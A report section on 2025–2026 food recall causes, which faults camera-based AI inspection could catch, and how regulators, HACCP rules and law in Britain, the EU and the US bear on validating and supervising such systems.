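In *Recalls a review of 2025*, a report for BRCGS, which sets safety standards for food factories, the food safety consultant Alec Kyriakides sorted the entries in official databases by cause. Two American tallies give numbers as well as shares. *Food for Thought 2026* (Tracy, Mela and Murray, 2026), a consumer group's report, counts the recalls that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the Department of Agriculture (USDA) announced. Stevens's industry commentary, *2025 recalls the year in review*, gives a much higher total.

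| Recalls in 2025 | Total | Undeclared allergens | Foreign objects | Packaging failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK (BRCGS) | – | 60% | 14% | – |
| Germany (BRCGS) | – | 18% | 18% | – |
| US (BRCGS) | – | 43% | 9% | – |
| US (Tracy and colleagues) | 320 | about 129 (40%) | 28 (9%) | – |
| US (Stevens) | 567 | 261 (46%) | 89 (16%) | 8 (1%) |

The eight packaging failures are recalls of swollen or bloated packs. One reason the American totals differ is that regulators don't announce every recall. In April 2025, for example, Wells Enterprises recalled 22 ice cream products because of plastic in them. Tracy and colleagues found that recall only in an FDA enforcement database, because the agency had not issued a news release.

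In both American tallies, recalls for foreign objects more than doubled in a year, from 12 to 28 in one and from 42 to 89 in the other. Stevens attributes 28 of the 89 to metal, 27 to plastic, 11 to wood and 4 to glass, so a metal detector could have helped with fewer than a third of the 89.

Allergens account for a much larger share of food recalls in the UK than of reported food problems in general. This is probably because only customers can act on food that is already in their kitchens, so a missing allergen usually calls for a public warning. The Food Standards Agency (FSA), the regulator for England, Wales and Northern Ireland, recorded 264 allergen incidents in 2024/25, about one in seven of all incidents. Johnson and Whitby (2026) told the agency's board in *Incidents & Resilience Annual Report 2025/26* that total incidents had since risen by 14% to 2,073. They also report that labelling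 incidents almost doubled, but mainly because a new computer system records a missing allergen as both an allergen incident and a labelling incident.

Few figures are available for 2026 so far. Food Manufacture's *Data* (2026) lists 11 British recalls for April, of which three concerned foreign objects, three allergens and one labelling. With so few recalls, one more would shift the shares by several percentage points.

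The EU publishes no comparable total. The European Commission's *2025 Annual Report Alert & Cooperation Network* (2026) counts 10,490 notifications exchanged by EU authorities, but these also cover pets, animal feed and plant health, and the report does not add up the food hazards across products. Of these notifications, 339 concerned confectionery. Labelling defects were the most common problem there, mainly wrong or misleading product names, faulty ingredient lists and failures to declare allergens properly. Some notifications reported metal or plastic fragments. Among 225 notifications on cocoa, coffee and tea, allergens and foreign objects each accounted for 5%, or about 11 notifications.

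Germany's food safety office, the BVL, reports 291 food recalls for 2025 in *Listerien sind häufige Ursache für Lebensmittel-Rückrufe* (2026) ("Listeria is a frequent cause of food recalls"). Ice cream and sweets made up 32 of them. If the German shares in the table apply to those 291, allergens and foreign objects each caused about 52.

### Four recent recalls

In November 2025 the American company Silvestri Sweets recalled 5-ounce bags of Choceur Holiday Bark, a candy sold at Aldi. The pecan, cranberry and cinnamon variety had gone into bags for the cookie butter variety, and the reverse, so one label omitted pecans and the other omitted wheat. The Borough of Wallington's *Silvestri Sweets Issues Voluntary Allergy Alert Undeclared Pecan and Wheat*, a New Jersey town's copy of the notice, gives a "temporary breakdown" in production and packaging as a possible cause.

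The company widened the recall in December. The California Department of Public Health lists the same four lot numbers for both varieties: 28525, 29225, 29925 and 30625. If the first three digits are the day of the year, the lots are a week apart and run from 12 October to 2 November. In that case, the mix-up may have happened more than once, although a company can also recall unaffected lots as a precaution.

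In the second recall, on 8 July 2025, Mondelēz Global (2025) recalled four carton sizes of Ritz cracker sandwiches because of faulty wrappers. Small packs of peanut butter crackers inside the cartons could be labelled as the cheese variety, although the cartons themselves had the right label, according to Hawai‘i Department of Health's *DOH Alerts Public About Mondelēz Global LLC Recall* (2025). Georgia Department of Agriculture's *Product Recalls* includes the company's explanation that a supplier's error may have left defects in the rolls of printed film. Nobody had reported an injury or illness.

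On 28 November Mondelēz Global recalled 70 cases of the same crackers, sold in eight states. The July recall had already covered their two date codes, so it evidently hadn't removed everything. Other companies have had the same problem. Tracy and colleagues report that in December 2025 the FDA said one chain had kept selling recalled infant formula in more than 175 shops.

The largest of the four recalls began on 4 October 2025, when Foster Poultry Farms recalled nearly 4 million pounds (about 1,800 tonnes) of chicken corn dogs, or battered sausages on a stick, because they might contain pieces of wood. It added 118,098 pounds two weeks later. The corn dogs had gone to shops, schools and other institutions across the United States, and six people reported injuries. Tracy and colleagues, who describe how the recall grew, don't say how the wood got into the food.

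The fourth was High Noon's recall of 12-packs of vodka seltzer on 29 July 2025, because some of the seltzer was in cans printed for Celsius, an energy drink. Penn State Food Safety (2025), a university blog that reproduces such notices, asks: "How does someone not see a different can during the filling step?"

### Which faults a surface camera could have caught

In three of the four recalls, the fault was visible on the outside of a pack. A camera above the filling line could have recorded the wrong can, and one beside the wrapping machine could have recorded the wrong film or bag. A camera at the end of the line would have missed the fault in the crackers, because it would have photographed only the cartons, which were correct.

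Software can check a label only against the label it expects. In December 2025 the bakery Atwater's recalled 197 cookie tins whose packaging didn't mention the almonds, pecans and walnuts inside. The recall notice attributes the omission to a temporary breakdown in labelling. A camera could have caught the mistake if someone stuck the wrong label on the tins, but not if the approved label itself left out the nuts, because every tin would have matched it.

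The records don't separate these two situations, so they can't show how many allergen recalls a camera could prevent. Food Manufacture's *Allergen errors most common cause of UK food recalls report finds* (2025) attributes 35% of FSA alerts in the first half of 2025 to allergen labelling errors. A label camera could have prevented at most that share of the UK alerts, and probably less. In Australia, FSANZ's *2025 food recall statistics released* names packaging errors, accidental cross-contamination and a failure to pass on ingredient changes as the main reasons for undeclared allergens. A camera can find a packaging error, but it usually can't see traces of nut from a badly cleaned machine. If nobody updates the label after a recipe change, the camera checks packs against the wrong reference.

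The wood was probably hidden in the sausage or under the batter, and X-ray machines are poor at finding wood. A camera might have caught it before the batter covered the sausage, but the software would still have had to tell it apart from the wooden stick that belongs in a corn dog. Plastic in ice cream raises a similar problem, as does possible glass in the frozen chicken that Ajinomoto Foods recalled in February 2026. Texas Department of State Health Services' *Food Alerts and Recalls Affecting Texas* lists that recall as expanding in March. None of these accounts specifies whether the object was on the surface or inside, so placing them among the hidden faults is an assumption.

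Ordinary cameras cannot detect bacteria at any step. Bacteria accounted for 96.42 million of the 138.50 million units in the FDA's 2025 food recalls, according to a count cited by Just Food (2026). No improvement in image models would have prevented a third-quarter recall of 10.59 million ice cream bars over concerns about Listeria, reported in Food Safety News' *Volumes of recalled food at both the FDA and FSIS have increased* (2025).

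Recall records include almost no faults visible on the product itself, which most of the detectors described earlier were built to find. The closest match in Stevens's breakdown is mould, with two recalls in 2025, and a mould patch may be too small to see when the product leaves the plant. Better detection of cracks and scratches would therefore reduce waste and complaints but prevent few recalls.

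### How each kind of escape causes harm

A hard or sharp object can break a tooth, cut the mouth or throat, or injure the gut. Under the FDA's compliance guide, food that is ready to eat or needs only heating meets the criteria for seizure if it contains a hard or sharp object 7 to 25 mm long. Objects under 7 mm rarely cause serious injury except in groups at special risk, such as infants, surgery patients and elderly people. The agency judges these cases, and those involving objects longer than 25 mm, individually.

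Objects of those sizes are easily large enough for a camera to detect if they are on the surface. At 0.47 mm per pixel, as in the pork belly study, a 7 mm splinter is about 15 pixels long. The bigger obstacle is that corn dogs with wood in them are rare. Foster recalled about 24 million corn dogs, assuming each weighs 75 grams. If one piece of wood in a hundred led to a reported injury, the six injuries would imply 600 pieces, or one in every 40,000 corn dogs. An inspection system with a false alarm rate of just 0.1% would reject about 40 sound corn dogs for every one with wood in it.

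Undeclared allergens are harmless to most people, but in someone with an allergy, the immune system reacts to proteins in the food, sometimes to very small amounts. The reaction can narrow the airways and make blood pressure collapse. *Tree Nut and Wheat Allergy Alert* (2025), from the charity FARE, reprints the holiday bark's warning of a "serious or life-threatening allergic reaction". Allergic people protect themselves mainly by reading labels, so a wrong label removes their main protection. Anyone who took a small pack of the crackers out of a lunchbox would have seen only the cheese label. The seltzer in energy drink cans poses a similar risk to children, drivers and people who avoid alcohol.

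A leaking seal does its damage later, by letting in air, moisture and microbes and, in some packs, letting out a protective gas. Chocolate contains too little water for most microbes to grow, so a leak is mainly a quality fault that makes it stale or turns its surface dull and whitish. In cooked meat or a ready meal, a leak is a safety fault because bacteria that enter through the gap can multiply before the use-by date and make someone ill.

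The eight recalls of swollen packs are a poor measure of such leaks. Gas from microbes inflates a pack only if the gas can't escape, so a pack with an open seal may stay flat while its contents spoil. Stevens describes swelling as a warning sign of a failure in the process or of contamination after it, and many swollen packs may have had good seals. A customer who finds spoiled food in a flat pack will probably throw it away, so the plant may never hear of the leak.

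A cosmetic fault usually costs the plant a refund at most, and the earlier example put a missed scratch at 50 cents. Suppose a plant wraps 100 bars a minute and checks the wrapper against the recipe once an hour. If someone loads the wrong film just after a check, 6,000 wrongly wrapped bars can leave before the next one. If one buyer in a hundred is allergic to the undeclared ingredient and each reaction costs €10,000, the mix-up would cost €600,000, compared with €3,000 for 6,000 scratched bars. These amounts are invented, and not every allergic buyer would eat the bar or react badly, but the mix-up would still cost more under much milder assumptions.

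### Why a wrong label is easy to find and still dangerous

Wrong labels are among the easiest faults for a machine to detect. Every pack of a product has the same artwork, with almost no natural variation, and the product name, barcode and ingredient list are always in the same place. Software can therefore compare a few fixed areas with a reference or read the barcode. A High Noon can and a Celsius can differ across most of their surface.

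Mix-ups also tend to affect many packs in a row, which gives the camera repeated chances to catch them. If it had an independent 2% chance of missing each wrong pack, it would miss the first three 8 times in a million. But the misses are unlikely to be independent, because wrong packs from the same roll are identical. A camera that accepts one because two varieties look alike may accept them all.

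The fault in the cracker recall could have been harder to catch. When only parts of a supplier's roll carry the wrong design, a worker who checks the start of the roll may see the correct film. A camera then has to check every pack, and the plant has to stop the line or remove the affected packs individually.

A wrong wrapper doesn't look damaged, so the software also needs a record of what is inside. This usually comes from the production order or from a worker who selects the product on a screen. If the line is making peanut butter crackers but the worker believes it is making cheese crackers, loads the cheese film and selects the cheese reference, the software approves every pack. A plant can avoid this by linking the reference to a separate check of the filling, such as a scan of the ingredient containers.

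A fault's severity is therefore separate from how easy it is to detect, as in the chocolate mould experiments. Participants found air bubbles and nut fragments equally easy to detect, although only the nut fragments can be dangerous, and they did far worse on fractures, which are mostly cosmetic. A plant that spent its inspection budget on the faults its staff miss most often would detect more fractures but might leave the wrapper unchecked.

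### What recall records leave out

Recall records include only the faults that someone discovered, reported and considered serious enough to recall. If two kinds of fault each escaped 1,000 times, and customers noticed one in ten of the first and one in a hundred of the second, the first would look ten times as common in the records. A person who swallows a small piece of plastic may never know, while an allergic reaction can lead investigators to the label within hours. This difference may partly explain the high share of allergens in recalls.

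Recall counts also rise and fall for reasons unrelated to safety. Tracy and colleagues point out that a company may announce the same recall again when it adds more products, and that more testing produces more recalls. An inspection system that stores its images could also increase the count, if a plant reviews them and finds a fault in a product it has already shipped. New Zealand Food Safety's *New report highlights food safety system at work* (2026) reports a fall from 88 recalls to 57 and warns that the number of recalls is not an accurate indicator of the risk to consumers.

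Recalls also vary enormously in size. According to Food Safety News, the USDA's food safety service oversaw 28 recalls in the first nine months of 2024 and 30 in the same period of 2025, but the quantity of food recalled rose from 7.91 million pounds to 59.99 million. Ranking causes by volume instead of by number of recalls can change their order. In the count of FDA recalls that Just Food cites, foreign objects affected 19.66 million units and undeclared allergens 15.99 million. No regulator compares these figures with the number of packs sold, so the records can't be used to calculate how often faults escape detection.

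In their recall notices, Silvestri Sweets and Atwater's describe temporary breakdowns, and Mondelēz refers to a supplier's error. None of them mentions an inspection system. A plant may have had no camera, or switched it off. The camera may have accepted the wrong pack, or flagged it correctly before the line failed to remove it. A company could describe any of these as a temporary breakdown. The notices are too vague to rule out an AI inspection failure in these recalls, and they can't show whether one has caused a recall elsewhere.

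Companies' post-incident analyses would be a better place to look. Food Safety News' *Incident levels steady for FSA but complexity increases* (2025) reports that labelling and cross-contamination were the top causes of allergen incidents in the analyses sent to the FSA, but this doesn't explain why a check missed the wrong label. The FSA publishes findings from such analyses every six weeks for animal feed and pet food. A similar series for human food could record whether a camera was in use, what result it gave and whether the line acted on it.

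## What regulators and food safety specialists ask for

Recall notices are too vague to show whether a camera failed, so regulators have to decide what to require of inspection systems without a record of past failures. In Britain, the FSA asked its Science Council, a panel of scientific advisers, how food businesses were likely to use AI and what that meant for the agency. The council published *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Food Safety and Authenticity* in response on 28 October 2025.

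### The Science Council's project

The FSA Science Council relied mainly on a one-day workshop in London on 9 June 2025. The 43 participants came from food businesses, regulators, certification bodies, universities and technology companies. Among them were staff of Nestlé, Aldi and Google Cloud, and Kyriakides, the consultant who sorted the 2025 recalls for BRCGS. Each person joined two discussions of 75 minutes. The four cases were hypothetical:

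- software that assesses the safety and labelling of new manufactured foods
- software that compiles the evidence for certification audits
- cameras that look for signs of disease in abattoirs
- software that checks import documents at ports

Afterwards, participants could write down the three issues they considered most important, and the Council combined the notes with published research and policy documents.

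The workshop collected expert opinion, a method the Council calls "expert elicitation" in *Science Council 2025 meetings* (2025). Nobody there tested a system or counted missed faults. Experts can name possible failures before anyone has seen them, but their remarks don't show how often those failures would happen. The speakers were anonymous, so readers can't tell whether a warning came from someone who runs such a system. Simon Pearson, who chaired the project, declared that he is a director of two companies that use AI, one in crop forecasting and one in mushroom harvesting. Pearson, Gregory and colleagues (2025), the Council members who carried out the project, say their conclusions are not necessarily the FSA's.

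The FSA Science Council made six recommendations. The agency should publish guidance stating that AI only supports decisions and that people remain accountable. It should also monitor how food businesses use AI, promote reliable data, support test standards and an industry code of practice, work with other regulators, and encourage research on how staff behave when they work with AI. The Council found no evidence that Britain currently needs new food safety law for AI. *Annual science update to the FSA Board* (Pierce, 2026) reported that the agency had considered all six in its work on AI, but this doesn't commit it to adopting them.

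### Cameras in the abattoir

Only the abattoir case, of the four, is about cameras. Meat inspectors and official veterinarians examine carcasses by eye for disease and contamination. In the hypothetical system, cameras photograph the carcasses, and a model trained on thousands of labelled images marks possible infections in real time. The FSA Science Council told participants beforehand that such a model might well match inspectors under controlled conditions, but it expected difficulties with changing light, the way carcasses hang, natural differences between animals, and rare diseases.

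Rare diseases worried the participants because a model can't learn signs that hardly appear in its training images. They asked for trials of six months or more in which inspectors check the AI's decisions, but six months would be short for a rare disease. If one carcass in 100,000 has the disease and an abattoir processes 1,000 carcasses a day, it would expect 1.3 cases in six months (about 130 working days) and have a 27% chance of seeing none. Collecting the 299 cases needed to show a miss rate below 1% would take about 115 years.

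Participants also proposed a shared, anonymous collection of images from many abattoirs, which is a more realistic way to gather rare cases. According to the FSA Science Council, they asked for it to include different lamps, camera angles and types of disease, as well as confirmed diagnoses. Without those diagnoses, a test using the images would measure only whether the model agrees with an inspector.

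Participants were also concerned about drift, and wanted the system to warn its operators when its results move away from the normal range. They also asked for regular tests by independent auditors and a new validation after any material change to the model or its training data. The system would start in supervised trials and gain autonomy in stages. Each stage would need predefined measures of success, and regulators might oversee each one.

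The participants' third concern was what they called "automation creep". Inspectors might gradually leave more of the judgement to the system, without any formal decision to do so, and lose the skill to notice its mistakes. Participants suggested pairing the AI with an inspector, defining the cases that only a person may decide, and keeping inspectors trained. Pairing alone is weak protection, since people in the chocolate mould experiments searched less of the picture when the AI pointed them to the wrong place. An inspector who examines the carcass before seeing the AI's verdict would give a more independent opinion.

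### When a camera is a critical control point

Food plants manage hazards with HACCP (hazard analysis and critical control points). A critical control point is a step where control is essential to prevent a food safety hazard or reduce it to an acceptable level. Cooking is a typical example, because there may be no later step that kills the bacteria that survive it.

Whether a camera is a critical control point depends on the hazard and on the rest of the line. A camera that looks for scratches on chocolate is a quality check, because scratches don't make chocolate unsafe. A camera that looks for glass is an extra check if an X-ray machine further along the line is the essential control. But if a camera looks for surface plastic that later machines can't detect, and the plant relies on it to keep the plastic out, it serves as a critical control point.

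The same equipment can be an essential control for one product but not for another. A seal camera on chocolate bars mostly protects freshness, while one on chilled ready meals may be the last check that keeps bacteria out. A camera that detects nut fragments can't be the essential control for nut allergens because it doesn't detect traces, so the plant has to rely on cleaning and separate equipment. For over-baked crackers, the oven's time and temperature are the control, and the camera only shows whether they were right.

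One camera may check for both scratches and plastic. If its model uses a single threshold for both, staff who loosen it to reject fewer scratched bars also let more plastic through. Separate thresholds for each type of fault would avoid this.

Under the principles of the Codex Alimentarius, the international collection of food standards, a critical control point needs both validation and verification. Validation is evidence, gathered before the plant relies on a control, that it can hold the hazard down to the required level. Verification is the regular checking afterwards that the control still works as intended. Here is how the two might look for a metal detector and for a camera:

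| Element | Metal detector | Camera looking for plastic on bars |
|---|---|---|
| Critical limit | No bar passes if it triggers the detector | No bar passes if its score is below the approved threshold |
| Monitoring | The detector scans every bar | The camera photographs every bar, and software checks brightness and focus |
| Validation | Tests show beforehand that the detector finds dangerous fragments in this product | Tests show beforehand that the model finds plastic of many colours, shapes and positions on this product |
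| Verification | Staff regularly send metal test pieces through | Staff regularly send plastic test pieces through and recheck some passed bars |
| Correction | After a failed test, staff hold everything made since the last good one | The same |

If a line makes 100 bars a minute and staff test it every two hours, a failed test means holding up to 12,000 bars.

In *Trust, but verify*, Muriki, a food safety and quality assurance manager, argues that an AI doing the job of a critical control point needs the same validation as any other critical control point. Muriki warns that vision systems are reaching production lines faster than the protocols for validating them. This is a practitioner's opinion, not a measurement, but the logic is hard to fault because the risk to the customer comes from what the plant relies on the camera to do. For example, a plant could install a camera as a quality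 check, later remove the workers who used to spot plastic, and end up with an essential control that nobody has validated.

The same standard is harder to meet with a neural network than with a metal detector. A detector that finds a 2 mm steel ball will also find a 5 mm steel ball in the same place, because a larger ball disturbs the magnetic field more. The plant can therefore learn something about all larger pieces of that metal from one test piece. A neural network, however, may reject a small blue splinter and pass a large white one, so validation has to cover each kind of plastic that could plausibly reach the line.

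Verification has limits too. Suppose staff send ten test pieces through in each shift. If a lamp fails and the model misses 30% of such pieces, staff will see at least one miss in 97% of shifts and will soon notice the problem. If the miss rate is only 5%, they will see a miss in just 40% of shifts. Even a sound model that misses 2% of the pieces would fail the test in 18% of shifts, so a rule to stop the line after any miss would often stop it needlessly. For the test in each shift, a plant could use pieces that a working system should always catch, and it could track faint faults separately over several weeks.

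### What changes when the model is retrained

The FSA Science Council considers a single validation insufficient because AI systems learn from new data. Many inspection models, however, change only when someone retrains them. They still need regular checks because the products and lighting change.

Retraining can change how the model responds to every kind of fault, including those that the new images don't show. For example, the old version might miss 10 of 500 stored faults and the new one only 6, but 4 of those 6 could be plastic splinters that the old one caught. The plant therefore can't rely on evidence about the old version. It should validate the new one on pieces that the developers didn't use for training, and compare the two versions fault by fault.

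A plant that keeps retraining its model until a version passes validation may approve one that passed by luck. A model that misses 1% of faults has about a 5% chance of catching all 299 faulty pieces in a validation test. If a plant tries 20 such models, each on new pieces, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. The plant can reduce this risk by using one set of pieces to choose a version, testing only that version on a second set, and recording failed attempts as well as successful ones.

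The Council wants suppliers to work with food businesses to validate their tools on real production data, and to disclose the tools' limitations. A supplier may update the software without the plant noticing, so a contract should require the supplier to announce each new version and let the plant keep the old one until the new one has passed validation. A system that keeps learning during production would be hard to fit into this scheme, because the version on the line would change after validation.

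### The law in December 2026

The EU's General Food Law, Regulation 178/2002, prohibits the sale of unsafe food and makes food businesses responsible for meeting the rules, whatever equipment they use. Article 5 of the EU's food hygiene regulation, 852/2004, requires most food businesses to identify their critical control points, set limits, monitor them, regularly verify that the system works, and keep records. They must also review the system when they change the product, the process or any step. Retraining an AI inspection model used at a critical control point would most naturally count as such a change. Britain kept both regulations after leaving the EU.

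Paul Armstrong, a director at the law firm Walker Morris, told the trade magazine New Food that a food business remains liable when an AI system fails to keep its food safe or traceable. A contract may let the business recover money from the supplier, but it doesn't transfer the business's legal duties.

In Britain, a business accused of selling unsafe food can defend itself under the Food Safety Act 1990 by proving that it took all reasonable precautions and exercised all due diligence. The Council therefore recommends keeping logs that record the AI's outputs separately from people's decisions. One workshop participant, imagining a recall at a plant with an AI-based X-ray system, predicted, "The FSA will want to know how the system has been trained." A plant that couldn't identify the model version or its last validation would have a weak defence.

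The FDA requires plants to validate many preventive controls, but section 117.160 of its food regulations exempts allergen controls. A plant that uses a camera to catch wrong labels therefore doesn't have to validate it formally, although undeclared allergens are the largest single cause of recalls in the American counts. Muriki's standard would be stricter than the law on this point.

The EU AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, and a camera that only inspects food is unlikely to count as one. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes education, employment, credit, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, but not food inspection. A system can also be high-risk if it is a safety component of a product regulated by EU safety law, such as a machine. An inspection camera is often part of a machine, but it probably isn't a safety component in this sense, because its errors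 endanger the person who eats the food rather than the person who operates the machine.

A recent amendment, Regulation 2026/1744 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026), further reduced the AI Act's relevance to machines. It took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review. SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms* reports that the Act no longer applies directly to products under the EU's Machinery Regulation. The European Commission can instead add AI requirements to the machinery rules. The Commission's guidelines on which systems are high-risk were still a draft in July (Paul, Weiss, *Next stop on the digital omnibus*), so what counts as high-risk may change.

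Even a system that does count as high-risk has no such duties yet. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, gives 2 December 2027 as the start date for the listed uses. For AI built into regulated products, the date is August 2028. A food plant that used its inspection software to rate individual workers, for instance by counting the faults each one passed, could bring that use under the high-risk rules through the employment category.

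The EU's revised Product Liability Directive explicitly includes software and AI, and it applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. It is unclear whether a customer injured by a splinter that the inspection software missed could use the directive against the software's maker. The directive doesn't relieve the food manufacturer of its own duties.

### Should a person have the final say?

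The Council writes that AI "must not replace human judgement" at HACCP decision points, and that people should make all safety-critical decisions. An expert interviewed in *Expert Q&A*, a series from the Institute of Food Technologists (IFT) in the United States, knows of no business that lets AI make food safety decisions alone and thinks none should.

The rule is unclear about what counts as a decision. If a person had to judge every item, a fast line like Loacker's could not comply. Metal detectors would break the rule too, because they routinely trigger the removal of packs nobody has examined. The TAVIL system already does the same with packs whose seals it classifies as faulty.

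On slower lines, a person's veto over each item can make food less safe. In the earlier calculation, a reviewer who could clear flagged bars raised escapes from 2 to about 12. In the second chocolate experiment, people who saw only the AI's verdict passed more than twice as many faulty moulds as the AI would have alone. The result could differ with a weaker AI, since radiologists detected far more diseased lungs than the software that advised them did.

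New Food advises plants to match human scrutiny to the consequences of an error. Sampling may be enough for low-risk uses, but a competent person may need to examine every case that affects allergens or product release. Examining every case makes sense if the person looks for faults that the AI missed. But if the person can also overrule the AI's rejections, it creates the most chances to release a faulty product where that would do the most harm.

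People can keep control in other ways, by deciding which hazards the camera must detect, how many sound bars the plant will reject to catch a faulty one, when to stop the line, and whether a new model may go into use. They can then audit the results. The Council's text leaves room for this, since it allows businesses to assign tasks to algorithms under human supervision, as long as a named and competent person is responsible for the process and the business validates and routinely verifies the tool. On this reading, the Council's text is compatible with the evidence against a veto.

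For safety faults, a plant could let staff reject anything the AI passes, but not release a rejected bar after only looking at it again. Willette Crawford, a consultant interviewed in the same IFT series, argues that AI can highlight a risk but cannot confirm contamination. A plant can throw a bar away without that confirmation, but it needs good evidence to release one, such as an X-ray image or the result of cutting open other bars from the batch.

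This rule wastes more food, but the cost can be modest. In the example of 100,000 bars, review saved about 97 sound bars for each extra faulty bar it let through. At 50 cents a bar, the rule therefore costs roughly €48 for each faulty bar kept off the market. If faults were 100 times rarer, that cost would rise to about €4,800, which is still less than the €10,000 assigned earlier to a missed glass fragment but far too much to spend on catching a scratch.

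Control through design and audits also has weaknesses. A model validated on known kinds of plastic may pass a new kind that a worker on the line would find odd. Plants therefore still need people near the line who know the product and have the authority to stop production. Managers can also approve a threshold they don't understand, which would repeat the problem of automation creep among managers.

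The Council suggests tracking how often staff challenge or overrule the AI. A falling number could mean that the model has improved or that staff have stopped checking. Managers can find out which by planting faulty pieces, as in a field trial, but setting the AI to pass them. If inspectors stop catching those pieces, the fall in overrides is a warning, even if the AI's own results look good.
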